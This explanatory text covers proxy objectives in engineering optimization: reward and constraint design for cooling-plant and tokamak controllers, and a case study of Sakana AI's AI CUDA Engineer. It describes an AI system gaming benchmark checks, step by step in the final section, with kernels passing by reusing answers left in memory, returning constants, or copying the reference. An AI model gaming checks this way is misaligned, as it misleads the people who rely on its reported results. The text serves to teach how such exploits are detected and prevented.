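A surrogate that predicts the whole flow can be checked similarly, by substituting its prediction into the flow equations and calculating the residual. *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction* (Lei, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the prediction as the first guess for a conventional solver. On airfoils from real optimization runs that lay outside the surrogate's training data, the solver reduced the median residual by more than seven orders of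 magnitude, and each generation of the search still ran 15.5 times faster than with conventional simulation. A surrogate that outputs only a drag coefficient can't be corrected this way. A small residual also doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. A checkerboard design, for example, balances the forces at every node, but its computed stiffness is too high.

Only a physical test can reveal model error, because every earlier check relies on some set of equations. A good test compares the optimized design with a physical baseline in the same wind tunnel or on the same test rig, so that errors in the apparatus affect both about equally. It also includes conditions that the optimizer never sampled, and it begins with measuring the finished shape, in case manufacturing smoothed away the features that produced the predicted gain.

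## Industrial plants: writing the objective and the constraints

A learned controller for an industrial plant keeps choosing settings for as long as the plant runs, whereas the search for a wing or a chip layout ends with a finished design. Engineers can measure the plant's electricity use directly from its meters, even if they trained the controller in an imperfect simulator. It is harder to express what a plant manager wants as a numerical objective.

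### From a goal to a reward

A chiller plant makes cold water for a large building's air conditioning. Its existing controller is a list of rules that decide which machines to run and the setpoint for each. A setpoint is a target, such as a water temperature of 45°F, that simple feedback loops work to hold. A learned controller normally replaces the rules but keeps the feedback loops.

Most learned controllers use reinforcement learning, which needs a reward after every time step. Training looks for a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions, with the highest expected total

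E[Σ γ^t × r(t)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Electricity use is easy to express as a reward, which can be minus the energy used in each step. Comfort and safety are harder to express this way. A manager wants room temperatures to stay within a range and machines to stay within their ratings, but has usually never considered how much electricity a degree of discomfort is worth. Engineers can put these limits in the reward, in a separate constraint, in the list of allowed actions, or in a device that works independently of the controller.

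### Putting a price on discomfort

The simplest approach subtracts a penalty:

reward = −(price × energy) − penalty × degree-hours outside the comfort range

One degree-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour. In a hypothetical building, letting a room drift 2 degrees outside its range for 3 hours saves 20 kWh, and electricity costs 0.10 per kWh. The drift saves 2.00 and adds 6 degree-hours of discomfort, so the controller breaks even at a penalty of 2.00 / 6, or about 0.33 per degree-hour. At a penalty of 0.30, it gains 0.20 by letting the room drift. At a penalty of 0.40, it would lose 0.40, so it keeps the room within its range.

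The break-even value changes whenever the saving does. If electricity rises to 0.15 per kWh, the break-even value becomes 0.50, and a penalty of 0.40 is no longer enough to prevent the drift. A hot afternoon on which the same drift saves 30 kWh has the same effect. In both cases the meters and the code are working correctly, and the controller is maximising the reward that its engineers wrote.

Squaring the temperature error, a common alternative, penalizes large drifts heavily but small ones very little. Suppose the saving is proportional to the drift, so that a drift of d degrees for 3 hours saves 1.00 × d. A squared penalty with weight p is then 3 × p × d², which is less than the saving whenever d is below 1 / (3p). For any value of p, some small drift therefore still improves the objective.

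A very large penalty makes violations rare, but the controller may then waste electricity by staying far from the limit, and the energy saving becomes a tiny part of the reward it learns from. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe live tests by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane in which some small violations were acceptable. They still found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" and chose another method.

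### A constraint with a multiplier

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, with states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(t) at each step, such as degree-hours of discomfort, and a limit d on its expected total:

maximise J_r = E[Σ γ^t × r(t)], subject to J_c = E[Σ γ^t × c(t)] ≤ d

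The usual way to solve it combines both parts into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

minimise over λ ≥ 0, maximise over policies: J_r − λ × (J_c − d)

The multiplier λ works like the penalty in the previous example, but training sets its value. After each round, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_c − d))

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the controller exceeds the limit and falls while it stays under. Engineers therefore have to state only the limit, which a building manager can do far more easily than name a price.

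Suppose the manager of the invented building allows an average of 1 degree-hour of discomfort per day. The algorithm updates the multiplier λ daily with a step size of 0.05. λ starts at 0.30, which is below 0.33, so the controller lets the room drift and incurs 6 degree-hours, 5 over the limit. λ rises to 0.55, and the controller keeps the room comfortable for the next five days while λ falls by 0.05 a day. λ is then back at 0.30, and the room drifts again.

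Discomfort averages exactly 1 degree-hour per day, so the controller meets its constraint. But one day in six is as uncomfortable as it would be without the constraint. An average limit may suit office temperatures but not compressor pressure, where a single excursion can break the machine.

The controller can violate even the average limit while λ is still settling. Teams can let λ settle in simulation first, but if they then freeze it, they again have a fixed penalty that goes out of date when the electricity price changes.

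### Action limits and interlocks

A controller that can choose water temperatures only between 40 and 52°F will never set 60°F. The software can check each action before sending it, so it can enforce this kind of limit every time. It cannot enforce a limit on room temperature in the same way, because room temperature also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Engineers can add a model that predicts the outcome of each action and discards actions likely to break a limit, but how well this protects the plant depends on how accurate the predictions are.

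An interlock is a separate device or program that monitors the plant, ideally with its own sensors, and overrides the controller when a reading crosses a threshold. It doesn't depend on the reward or on what the controller learned. Its response is limited, though, typically to shutting equipment down or handing control to a simpler system.

| Method | What engineers must specify | What it ensures | How it fails |
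|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | A price for each violation | Nothing strictly | The controller breaks the limit whenever doing so pays |
| Constraint with a multiplier | A limit on the average or total | The average, once the multiplier has settled | Bad individual days, and violations during learning |
| Limits on actions | A permitted range for each setting | Every action stays in range | Permitted actions can still have bad results |
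| Independent interlock | A threshold and a response | A response at the threshold, if the sensor and device work | Unwanted shutdowns, and conflicts with a controller trained without it |

### Power usage effectiveness

A controller can stay within every limit and still reduce the wrong quantity. Data centres commonly measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site draws divided by the power its computing equipment draws. A PUE of 1.20 means that cooling and other overheads add 20% to the computing load.

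In another invented example, a controller supplies slightly warmer air to the servers. The chillers do less work, but the servers' own fans speed up to compensate. Those fans run on the servers' power supply, so the meters record their energy use as computing.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing load, including server fans (kW) | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Cooling and other overhead (kW) | 200 | 160 |
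| Total (kW) | 1,200 | 1,210 |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The controller has improved PUE while raising the site's power draw by 10 kW, or 87,600 kWh over a year. PUE would have fallen even if cooling power had risen by 9 kW instead of falling by 40 kW, because the extra fan power counts as IT power, the denominator of PUE. More accurate meters would not close this proxy gap.

One fix is to meter the fans separately and count them as cooling. The computing load then stays constant in the example, and the ratio rises as it should. Another fix is to minimise total power for a fixed amount of computing work. If the amount of work weren't fixed, a controller could save electricity by letting servers overheat, because they slow themselves down when they get too hot.

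### Google's data centres

Google trained its first cooling system on PUE. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on stored sensor readings to predict a data centre's future PUE. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended actions would stay within operating limits. Human operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out.

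Evans and Gao report a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. These figures imply that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, a 15% cut in overhead would lower PUE to 1.17 and total energy by 2.5%.

The published evidence is a graph of one typical day, on which PUE dropped when the system was on and rose again when it was off. Switching a controller on and off at the same site is a fair comparison, but one day covers a narrow range of weather. The graph also can't show whether server fans took on some of the cooling load, because PUE counts their energy as IT energy. A figure for cooling energy would miss this too if it left those fans out.

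Two years later, Google let the software control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and picks the actions with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfy the safety constraints. It ignores actions whose effects it can't predict confidently. The chosen actions must then pass a list of limits that the operators wrote, followed by a second list in the data centre's local control system. Operators can switch back to the old rules at any time, and the system automatically falls back to a neutral state if it breaks a safety constraint. Google also confined the controller to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings.

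The reported improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, measured in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling (a ton is a rate of about 3.5 kW of heat removed). This measure can also improve while electricity use rises. A plant that delivers 1,000 tons at 0.60 kW per ton uses 600 kW, while one that overcools the building with 1,100 tons at 0.57 kW per ton looks 5% more efficient but uses 627 kW. Google's controller minimised predicted energy, so its objective didn't reward overcooling, but the 30% still isn't a direct measure of electricity saved. A comparison with past performance also can't separate the controller's effect from other changes at the site.

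Whether this was reinforcement learning is disputed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as confirmed, since the public record may describe predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the plant. Luo and colleagues say their reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to Google's. Both choose among candidate actions using predicted energy use, so any factors missing from the predictions matter more than the label.

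### Two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues tested their controller on a university's chiller plant and on a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The reward for each five-minute step is the negative of the chiller plant's energy use. The controller chooses 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run.

At each step, the controller generates up to 100,000 combinations that satisfy all the action limits. Ten neural networks predict each one's energy use and its effect on the readings that have limits. The controller adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average and discards any action for which the sum breaks a limit. If the limit is 45°F, for example, an average prediction of 44.4°F passes with a standard deviation of 0.4 but not with one of 0.8. The controller usually takes the remaining action with the lowest sum of average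 predicted energy use and standard deviation. In 5% of steps, it tries a promising action with less certain predictions to collect new data.

Writing down the limits took a lot of work. Facility managers could easily recognise bad situations but had never had to list them all in advance, let alone as inequalities. The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Some conflicted, so the controller occasionally had no permitted action. Others were too strict, which the team discovered by comparing the controller's choices with those produced by Trane's existing rules. Several times, the rules had led to an action the controller would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it.

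An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the controller's recommendations. The plant went back to its old rules if the controller violated a limit by too much or produced no action, and either company could switch the controller off. Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rules ran on alternating days. The team discarded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex, while violating the limits about as often as the rules did. This is stronger evidence than Google's because both controllers ran under nearly the same weather and demand. Trane had also tuned its rules beforehand, so the baseline was probably better than an average plant's.

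There are still reasons to expect somewhat smaller savings elsewhere. The controller saved most in cool weather at low loads, and the tests ran between seasons, not through a full summer. The team also weighted its results by the time spent in each condition, which could overstate the electricity saved if it averaged percentages. Suppose a plant spends half its hours at 200 kW, where the controller saves 20%, and half at 600 kW, where it saves 5%. The average of the percentages is 12.5%, but the plant saves 8.75% of its electricity.

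The reward also excludes electricity used outside the chiller plant, including any extra power that fans elsewhere in the building need if warmer water forces them to blow more air. PUE similarly doesn't count server fans' power as overhead.

The team ran into a separate proxy problem when choosing which prediction model to deploy. Models with low prediction error often ignored the controller's actions completely. The historical data came from fixed rules that rarely varied their settings, so a model could predict energy use well from weather and load alone but be useless for choosing settings. With help from cooling experts, the team wrote a few dozen tests of cause and effect, such as how energy use should change when one of two chillers switches off. It used the average result on these tests to decide what to deploy, and accepted a higher prediction error in some cases.

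### When a controller satisfies the sensor

One improvement that Luo and colleagues list comes close to an evaluator exploit. Water leaving the plant could be no warmer than 45°F, as measured by a sensor in the main supply pipe. Each chiller controlled its water temperature with its own sensor, which read 2°F higher, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that the supply sensor measured as 43°F. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy.

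If the chiller's sensor was wrong, the water was at 45°F and the controller had corrected for the fault. If the supply sensor was wrong, the water was at 47°F and the plant was violating its limit while it recorded compliance. The first explanation is more likely, since the team shows an example of a similar disagreement that shrank or jumped when technicians recalibrated the chiller sensors. But the controller would have behaved the same way in both cases, because it had learned to predict only the supply sensor's reading.

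Evans and Gao, Gamble and Gao, and Luo and colleagues describe no clearer case of a live controller gaming its objective. All three accounts come from the teams that built the systems, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Simulated buildings

Most building controllers are never installed in a real building. BOPTEST, a simulation framework for comparing them, provides virtual buildings with weather, occupants and heating equipment. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control* (2025), a controller runs a simulated heat pump and receives a reward based on the occupants' thermal discomfort. Such a reward also needs an energy term, because otherwise it doesn't penalize electricity use.

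In *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)*, Mostafavi, Song and colleagues (2023) train fast surrogate models, plan with them, and test the resulting controllers on BOPTEST's physics-based building models. Because planning and scoring use different models, a controller that exploits the surrogate's errors gains nothing from them in the test. *SINERGYM* (2024) presents a similar testbed and criticizes the field's lack of an established benchmark for reinforcement learning.

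Tests in a virtual building need no supervision, and every controller can run under identical weather. The results still depend on that building, including how its occupants behave.

### Tokamaks

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas, inside a ring-shaped vessel, with the aim of producing fusion power. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, too fast for an operator to approve each action.

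Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained controllers in simulation and ran them on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The controller reads magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times per second. For each target, such as the plasma's shape or electric current, the reward function converts the error into a score between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores, giving extra weight to the worst ones, so the controller can't earn a high reward by perfecting the easy targets and neglecting the rest.

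When a simulated run exceeds a limit, such as the maximum coil current, the run stops and the controller receives a large negative reward. The researchers used the same technique to keep the controller out of conditions that the simulator models poorly. They warn that this training doesn't guarantee that the plasma will stay under control. A machine that can't tolerate a disruption (a sudden loss of the plasma) should also have an interlock or a simpler backup controller.

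In the main test, the average shape error was 0.75 cm against a goal of 2 cm, and the current was off by 0.62 kiloamperes against a goal of 5. In another run, the researchers specified only the position and current, and the controller produced a rounder plasma that doesn't have the usual vertical instability. This was a sensible choice, but a physicist who wanted a tall plasma and forgot to specify it would have got the wrong shape despite an excellent score.

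Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, tried to improve accuracy by changing the reward. Under the original settings, which appear to be in metres, the shape score reached its maximum of 1 once the error fell to 0.5 cm, so reducing the error further did not raise the score. Under a stricter version, an error of 0.5 cm scored about 0.71, and only a perfect shape scored 1.

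In simulation, this cut the average error on a simple task from 0.567 to 0.201 cm. On a harder task that required moving the plasma through several shapes, training with the strict reward from the start failed because early attempts all scored close to zero, which gave the controller little information about how to improve. Training with the loose reward and then switching to a strict one cut the error in the targeted feature by 57%.

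The researchers then ran the simple task on the real machine:

| Controller | Shape error in simulation (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated training, original reward | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated training, strict reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The strict reward lowered the simulated error by 49% and raised the real error by 24%, a proxy gap of 73 percentage points. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precise controller may have handled this less well. Each real error comes from a single run, so chance may explain the difference between 0.698 and 0.863. The measured shape is also an estimate from magnetic readings, typically accurate to about 1 cm according to Degrave and colleagues. When the updated training improved simulated scores, real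 results improved too, but at these error levels a further gain in simulation was no longer evidence of a real one.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, worked on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. They wanted high plasma pressure without the tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, often ending the run. A neural network predicts the likelihood T of an instability 25 milliseconds ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is

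- the predicted pressure, if T is below a threshold k
- k − T, otherwise

With a threshold of 0.5 and a normalized pressure of 2.0, a T of 0.45 gives a reward of 2.0, while a T of 0.55 gives −0.05. Going even slightly over the threshold loses the entire pressure reward, so the controller can't accept a little more risk for a little more pressure, as the building controller did with comfort. The threshold limits only the predicted risk, so the actual risk can still be too high if the prediction is too low.

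The team tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, with one run each. The two looser controllers kept the plasma stable to the planned end of the main phase. The strictest one kept the predicted risk very low for several seconds and then lost the plasma. The predictor gave about 300 milliseconds of warning, and the controller tried to reduce the heating power, but the power was already at a minimum that the operators had set for another reason. The strictest controller relied on lowering the power, so it kept hitting this minimum, which its training had not included.

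Three runs are too few to establish the best threshold, but the cause of the failure is clear enough to suggest that engineers should build every limit and interlock of the real plant into the training environment. If they leave one out, making the controller more cautious can push it into that limit.

More recent work extends these methods. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) trains a controller in simulation to work directly from DIII-D's magnetic readings, without first estimating the plasma's shape. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) studies how to ramp a plasma down. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) applies the approach to another machine. For commercial cooling, the 2026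 survey of reinforcement learning in economics still relies on Luo and colleagues' work in two buildings, which it describes as field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

### What to log and review

A team can't tell from the reward whether the reward is right, so its logs need to cover things the controller isn't scored on.

| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The action the controller requested and the action the plant carried out | Limits that override the controller, like the minimum power on DIII-D |
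| Raw readings from every sensor, including duplicates, with calibration dates | A limit that the plant meets only according to a faulty sensor |
| Predicted energy use and predicted readings, beside what happened | Errors that grow in the conditions the controller prefers |
| Total site power, fan power and complaints from occupants | Costs that the controller has shifted outside its reward |
| Every override, fallback and interlock trip, with the reason | Conflicting limits, or a controller that depends on its safety systems |
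| The version of the model, the reward and the list of limits | Which change altered the controller's behaviour |

Version records matter most when the controller keeps learning. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day, so its behaviour in October came from a different model than its behaviour in July.

Reviewers should look at how close the plant runs to each limit. An energy-saving controller will often sit right at a limit because the last fraction of a degree still saves electricity. That isn't cheating, but it makes the exact limit and the accuracy of its sensor much more important than under rules that left a margin. A 2°F sensor error does no harm to a plant that normally runs 4°F below its limit.

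The team should also keep using the old rules on some days after the trial ends. Suppose daily energy use, adjusted for weather, varies by 15% from day to day. Alternating controllers for 90 days gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, enough to detect a 9% saving but not a 3% one. Running the old rules on one day in ten for a year reduces the error to about 2.6 points. It also keeps the baseline current as the equipment ages and keeps the operators familiar with the system they will need if they have to switch the controller off.

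Every penalty should be checked again when the electricity price, the building's use or the equipment changes. For the building with the drifting room, this means recalculating the money saved by the drift per degree-hour of discomfort and comparing it with the penalty.

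## The AI CUDA Engineer: how wrong kernels passed the check

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Few engineers can write fast CUDA code, so automating the work would be valuable. The published accounts of live plant controllers contain no clear evaluator exploit, but the AI CUDA Engineer produced one. The exploit inflated some of the published speedups, and people outside the company found it within four days of the launch.

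### What KernelBench measures

Sakana AI scored its system on KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task supplies code written in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Cognition's *Kevin-32B* describes the goal as replacing the PyTorch operators with optimized CUDA kernels. Level 1 has 100 basic operations, such as matrix multiplications. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel can fuse so that the data passes through the GPU fewer times. Level 3 has 50 larger pieces of neural networks.

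The PyTorch code, called the reference, supplies both the correct output and the baseline time. The harness, the program that runs the evaluation, runs the reference and the new kernel on random inputs and checks that their outputs agree within a tolerance. If they do, it times both and divides the reference's time by the kernel's to get the speedup. A kernel that takes 2 milliseconds when the reference takes 3 has a speedup of 1.5.

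KernelBench also has a measure called fast_p, which *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes as whether a kernel is both correct and at least p times as fast as the reference. A correct kernel with a speedup of 1.5 counts under fast_1 but not under fast_2.

A kernel that fails the correctness check gets no credit for speed, but nothing limits the speedup of a kernel that passes. An empty kernel finishes almost instantly, so it would beat every kernel that does the work if the check ever accepted it.

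### The claim and the correction

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 20 February 2025) describes a system in which language models first translate PyTorch code into a CUDA kernel. An evolutionary search then generates 40 more kernels for each task, in ten batches of four. For each batch, the models receive up to five kernels that passed the check, sorted from slowest to fastest.

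The overall results were modest. Of the 250 tasks, 186 ended with a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch. The median speedup was 1.52 among those 186 and 1.34 across all tasks. The publicity emphasized the extremes, with Sakana AI claiming that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch on common operations and up to five times faster than existing CUDA kernels (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

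Outside engineers then ran the published kernels and found that one Sakana AI had advertised as 150 times faster than PyTorch was actually three times slower. This is consistent with the kernel skipping most of its work when the harness timed it. The report now credits an X user, main_horse, with helping to identify the exploit.

By 24 February, Sakana AI had admitted, in a statement Halfacree quotes, that the system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized to readers, said it had strengthened the harness, and promised a revised paper. In the 24 February issue of the newsletter *Import AI 401*, Clark (2025) reported the exploit but still expected AI-driven optimization to produce at least one widely used CUDA kernel by the end of 2025.

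The same six researchers published the revision in September 2025 as a new paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It uses newer language models and introduces its own benchmark, robust-kbench, but doesn't correct the February speedups one by one.

Sakana AI withdrew its announcement, including the claim of speedups of 10 to 100 times. The project's web page now shows only the September paper's abstract and a link to the paper. The February report is still online with its original results, including speedups of at least 50 times for some fused 3D convolutions and for diagonal matrix multiplication, and it still describes more than 17,000 kernels as verified. The researchers added a paragraph to it in which they admit the memory exploit and say they have made the harness more robust.

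### An answer left in memory

The exploit depended on the order in which the harness ran the two programs.

1. The harness ran the PyTorch reference, which wrote the correct answer to a block of GPU memory.
2. The harness ran the new kernel, which requested a block for its own output. PyTorch recycles memory that earlier work has finished with and doesn't erase it first, so the kernel could receive the block that still held the correct answer.
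3. The kernel wrote little or nothing to the block and returned it as its output.
4. The harness compared this output with the reference's answer, found no difference, and recorded the kernel as correct.
5. The harness timed the kernel, which had done almost no work, and recorded a huge speedup.

The block matches whether the harness compares it with a saved copy of the answer or with itself.

It is normal for fast code to request memory without clearing it, because clearing takes time and is unnecessary when a kernel overwrites every element. The mistake was to assume that the kernel had computed whatever the memory contained.

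In this invented example, the task is to double the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, but a faulty kernel computes only the first result.

| | Reference runs first | New kernel runs first |
|---|---|---|
| Memory block before the kernel starts | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Memory block after the kernel finishes | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Comparison with the correct answer | Match | Mismatch |

Running the new kernel first exposes the fault because the correct answer isn't in memory yet. A correct kernel passes in either order, so one whose result depends on the order is almost certainly broken.

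Changing the order isn't a complete fix. If the harness repeats the check with new random inputs, the memory may hold the reference's answer from the previous round. An empty kernel would leave that answer in place and should fail, unless the task has nearly the same answer for every input, as several KernelBench tasks did. A stronger test would also fill the output block with junk values before each run.

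This exploit wasn't unique to Sakana AI's system. *KernelBench v0.1*, a later post from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, lists empty kernels that reuse the reference's memory among the common exploits. Another is to write a CUDA kernel, never call it, and get the answer from an ordinary library function.

Baronio and colleagues, who trained a model called Kevin on KernelBench tasks, had to block a similar shortcut. Smaller models in their early experiments often copied the PyTorch reference into their answers. Stronger models sometimes wrote CUDA for the simple operations in a level 2 task and left the difficult ones in PyTorch. The researchers added a strict format check that gives zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's functional operators. The check stops a kernel from calling the reference, but it can't detect an empty kernel that gets the answer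 from recycled memory.

Sakana AI wrote of "a number of cases" in its statement and of "a small percentage of cases" in the amended report. Even a small percentage could have affected many of the best results, because the search keeps the fastest kernel that passes. If each of the 40 kernels for a task had an independent 2% chance of triggering the exploit, about 55% of tasks would have at least one kernel that did.

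The system's design could also spread an exploit. An empty kernel that passed the check would have come last in the list of examples shown to the models, the position meant for the best one. A later stage retrieves archived kernels as examples for similar tasks, so the exploit could have reached those tasks too.

### Answers that are too easy to match

Even with the memory flaw fixed, the tasks themselves have lesser problems. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined KernelBench in February 2025. Lange and colleagues' September paper reports that METR found about 40 problematic tasks, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that METR's filters removed 43. Lange and colleagues modelled their five filters on METR's.

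| Filter | It removes a task if | What a kernel could get away with |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | All outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01 | Returning zeros |
| Output variation | Outputs have a standard deviation below 0.01 across random seeds | Returning a stored constant |
| Variation within the output | Values are nearly uniform along one of the output's dimensions | Calculating one value and copying it |
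| Input impact | Changing the random input changes the output by less than 0.01 | Ignoring the input |
| Reference quality | A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judges the reference inefficient or redundant | Beating a wasteful reference |

Softmax, a standard operation that turns a list of numbers into positive fractions adding up to 1, shows the problem with small outputs. If the list has 1,000 numbers, the average fraction is 0.001. A kernel that returns only zeros is then typically wrong by about 0.001, so a harness that allows errors of 0.01, a sensible tolerance for outputs around 1, would usually accept it.

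The most extreme example in Lange and colleagues' paper also involves softmax. One level 2 task averages the results of a 3D convolution down to a single value at each position and then applies softmax to that value. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the final output is the same constant for any input. The system's kernel returned this constant and recorded a speedup of 124.

Someone skimming that kernel's code could easily take it for a genuine implementation, because it contains the nested loops of the full convolution. But its output doesn't depend on their result, and a compiler can delete loops whose results go unused, which probably explains most of the speedup. A better correctness check on this task could not have rejected the kernel, since its answer is right for every input. Only a better task would help, and the Stanford group has since repaired tasks in which a softmax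 after an average produced all 1s.

The kernel in the other printed example is correct and efficient, but its 51-fold speedup over the PyTorch reference is misleading because of the baseline. A diagonal matrix has nonzero values only along its diagonal, so multiplying another matrix by it only requires scaling each row. The kernel uses this shortcut and the reference doesn't.

KernelBench also tested each kernel on only one input configuration. If a task always uses matrices with 512 columns, a kernel with the number 512 written into its loops would pass every test and then give wrong results, or crash, on a matrix with 700 columns. The random inputs don't help because they change the matrix's values but not its size.

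A kernel that gives correct answers at every input size may still be fast at only one. Lange and colleagues checked correctness under several settings but optimized speed for a single input size. When they timed the kernels on other sizes, those for two simple operations became slower relative to PyTorch, while those for a more complex block from ResNet, an image recognition network, kept their advantage. Baronio and colleagues likewise consider their own speedups accurate only for the dimensions and GPUs they tested.

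### How much of the speedup remained

Lange and colleagues ran their new system on the 200 tasks in levels 1 and 2 of KernelBench. Excluding the contaminated tasks reduced the average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49.

The filters flagged 88 tasks, 19 from level 1 and 69 from level 2. If both figures are plain averages over every task, the excluded tasks must have had an average speedup of about 5.2 times. A few fake speedups could account for much of that. For example, five kernels at 80 times would contribute 400 of the excluded tasks' total of 459.

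The memory exploit and constant answers don't explain the whole drop. Only 26 of the 88 tasks failed one of the four numerical filters. The other 62 are on the list only because Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the reference wasteful, and a kernel can beat a wasteful reference without an exploit. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab kept some tasks that METR had flagged because it considered their unusual or redundant operations standard in real-world use. The figure of 1.49 is much better evidence of the system's ability than 3.13, but it could be somewhat too low if engineers run code like the excluded references.

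The replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, has tasks from common neural networks, including ResNet-18, the Llama language model and an image classifier. It tests each kernel with several sets of starting values and input configurations, and measures runtime in more than one way. Some tasks also cover the backward pass, which is used in training. The new system's kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass. This is far below the original claim, but a 2.5-fold speedup would still be useful.

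Lange and colleagues also use language models to read each proposed kernel before it reaches a GPU, because compiling one takes at least a minute. Three verifiers look for different faults:

| Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compilation errors | 0.82 |
| Memory access errors | 0.80 |
| Numerical errors | 0.73 |

The researchers tuned each verifier on 30 kernels, half of them correct, so guessing would score 0.5. With so few kernels, the standard error on an accuracy of 0.73 is about 0.08. They report that the tuned instructions also worked on about 20 kernels not used in tuning.

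These accuracies are good enough for a filter. In each round, the system proposes eight kernels and runs the four with the best verdicts on the GPU. This filtering raised the share of valid kernels in forward passes from 55–70% to 80–85%. A mistaken verdict wastes a GPU run or discards a good kernel, but the system still uses the hardware test to determine which kernels are correct.

The verifiers couldn't replace that test. The numerical verifier is the most relevant to kernels that return wrong answers, but it is also the least accurate. If it wrongly accepts 27% of bad kernels, about 11 will pass when a search proposes 40 of them.

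### Warning signs before publication

Sakana AI had already seen much the same exploit. Halfacree's original article, written before the admission, reports that the company had thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. That discovery should have prompted a test for kernels that reused the reference's output, such as running the kernels in the opposite order or in a separate process.

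Lange and colleagues also knew that some of the tasks were faulty. Their February report cites METR's findings, which are dated 14 February, six days earlier. They kept every task so that they could compare their results directly with KernelBench's. This was reasonable for the comparison, but a poor basis for advertising the largest speedups, since faulty tasks tend to produce them.

The AI CUDA Engineer team checked its top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs and for obviously exploitative code. But six of the eight kernels that the February report's tables highlight for levels 1 and 2 were for tasks that the September filters later excluded. Four of those six tasks fail purely numerical filters, which need only a few runs of the reference with different random seeds. These four include the task with a constant softmax, which the report lists with a speedup of 84, and one that normalizes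 groups of numbers and then averages them, which gives nearly the same answer for any input.

The second task provided another clue, because a simple translation into CUDA was already 112 times faster than PyTorch, although the instructions didn't ask for speed. Specialists wrote PyTorch's operations, so a literal translation should rarely beat them by much. According to the report, matrix multiplication kernels were hard to improve because PyTorch's versions are already so well optimized.

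A calculation from the chip's specifications would have exposed some impossible results. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in a 16-bit format, which takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second in this format, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data to and from memory takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the arithmetic. Any kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds has skipped some of the work.

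The same limit caps the possible speedup. A kernel for this multiplication could be 100 times faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least 13.8 milliseconds, using 1% or less of the chip's peak speed. An empty kernel would usually fail this test, but the kernel for diagonal matrices could pass it, because scaling rows takes far less arithmetic than the reference's full multiplication.

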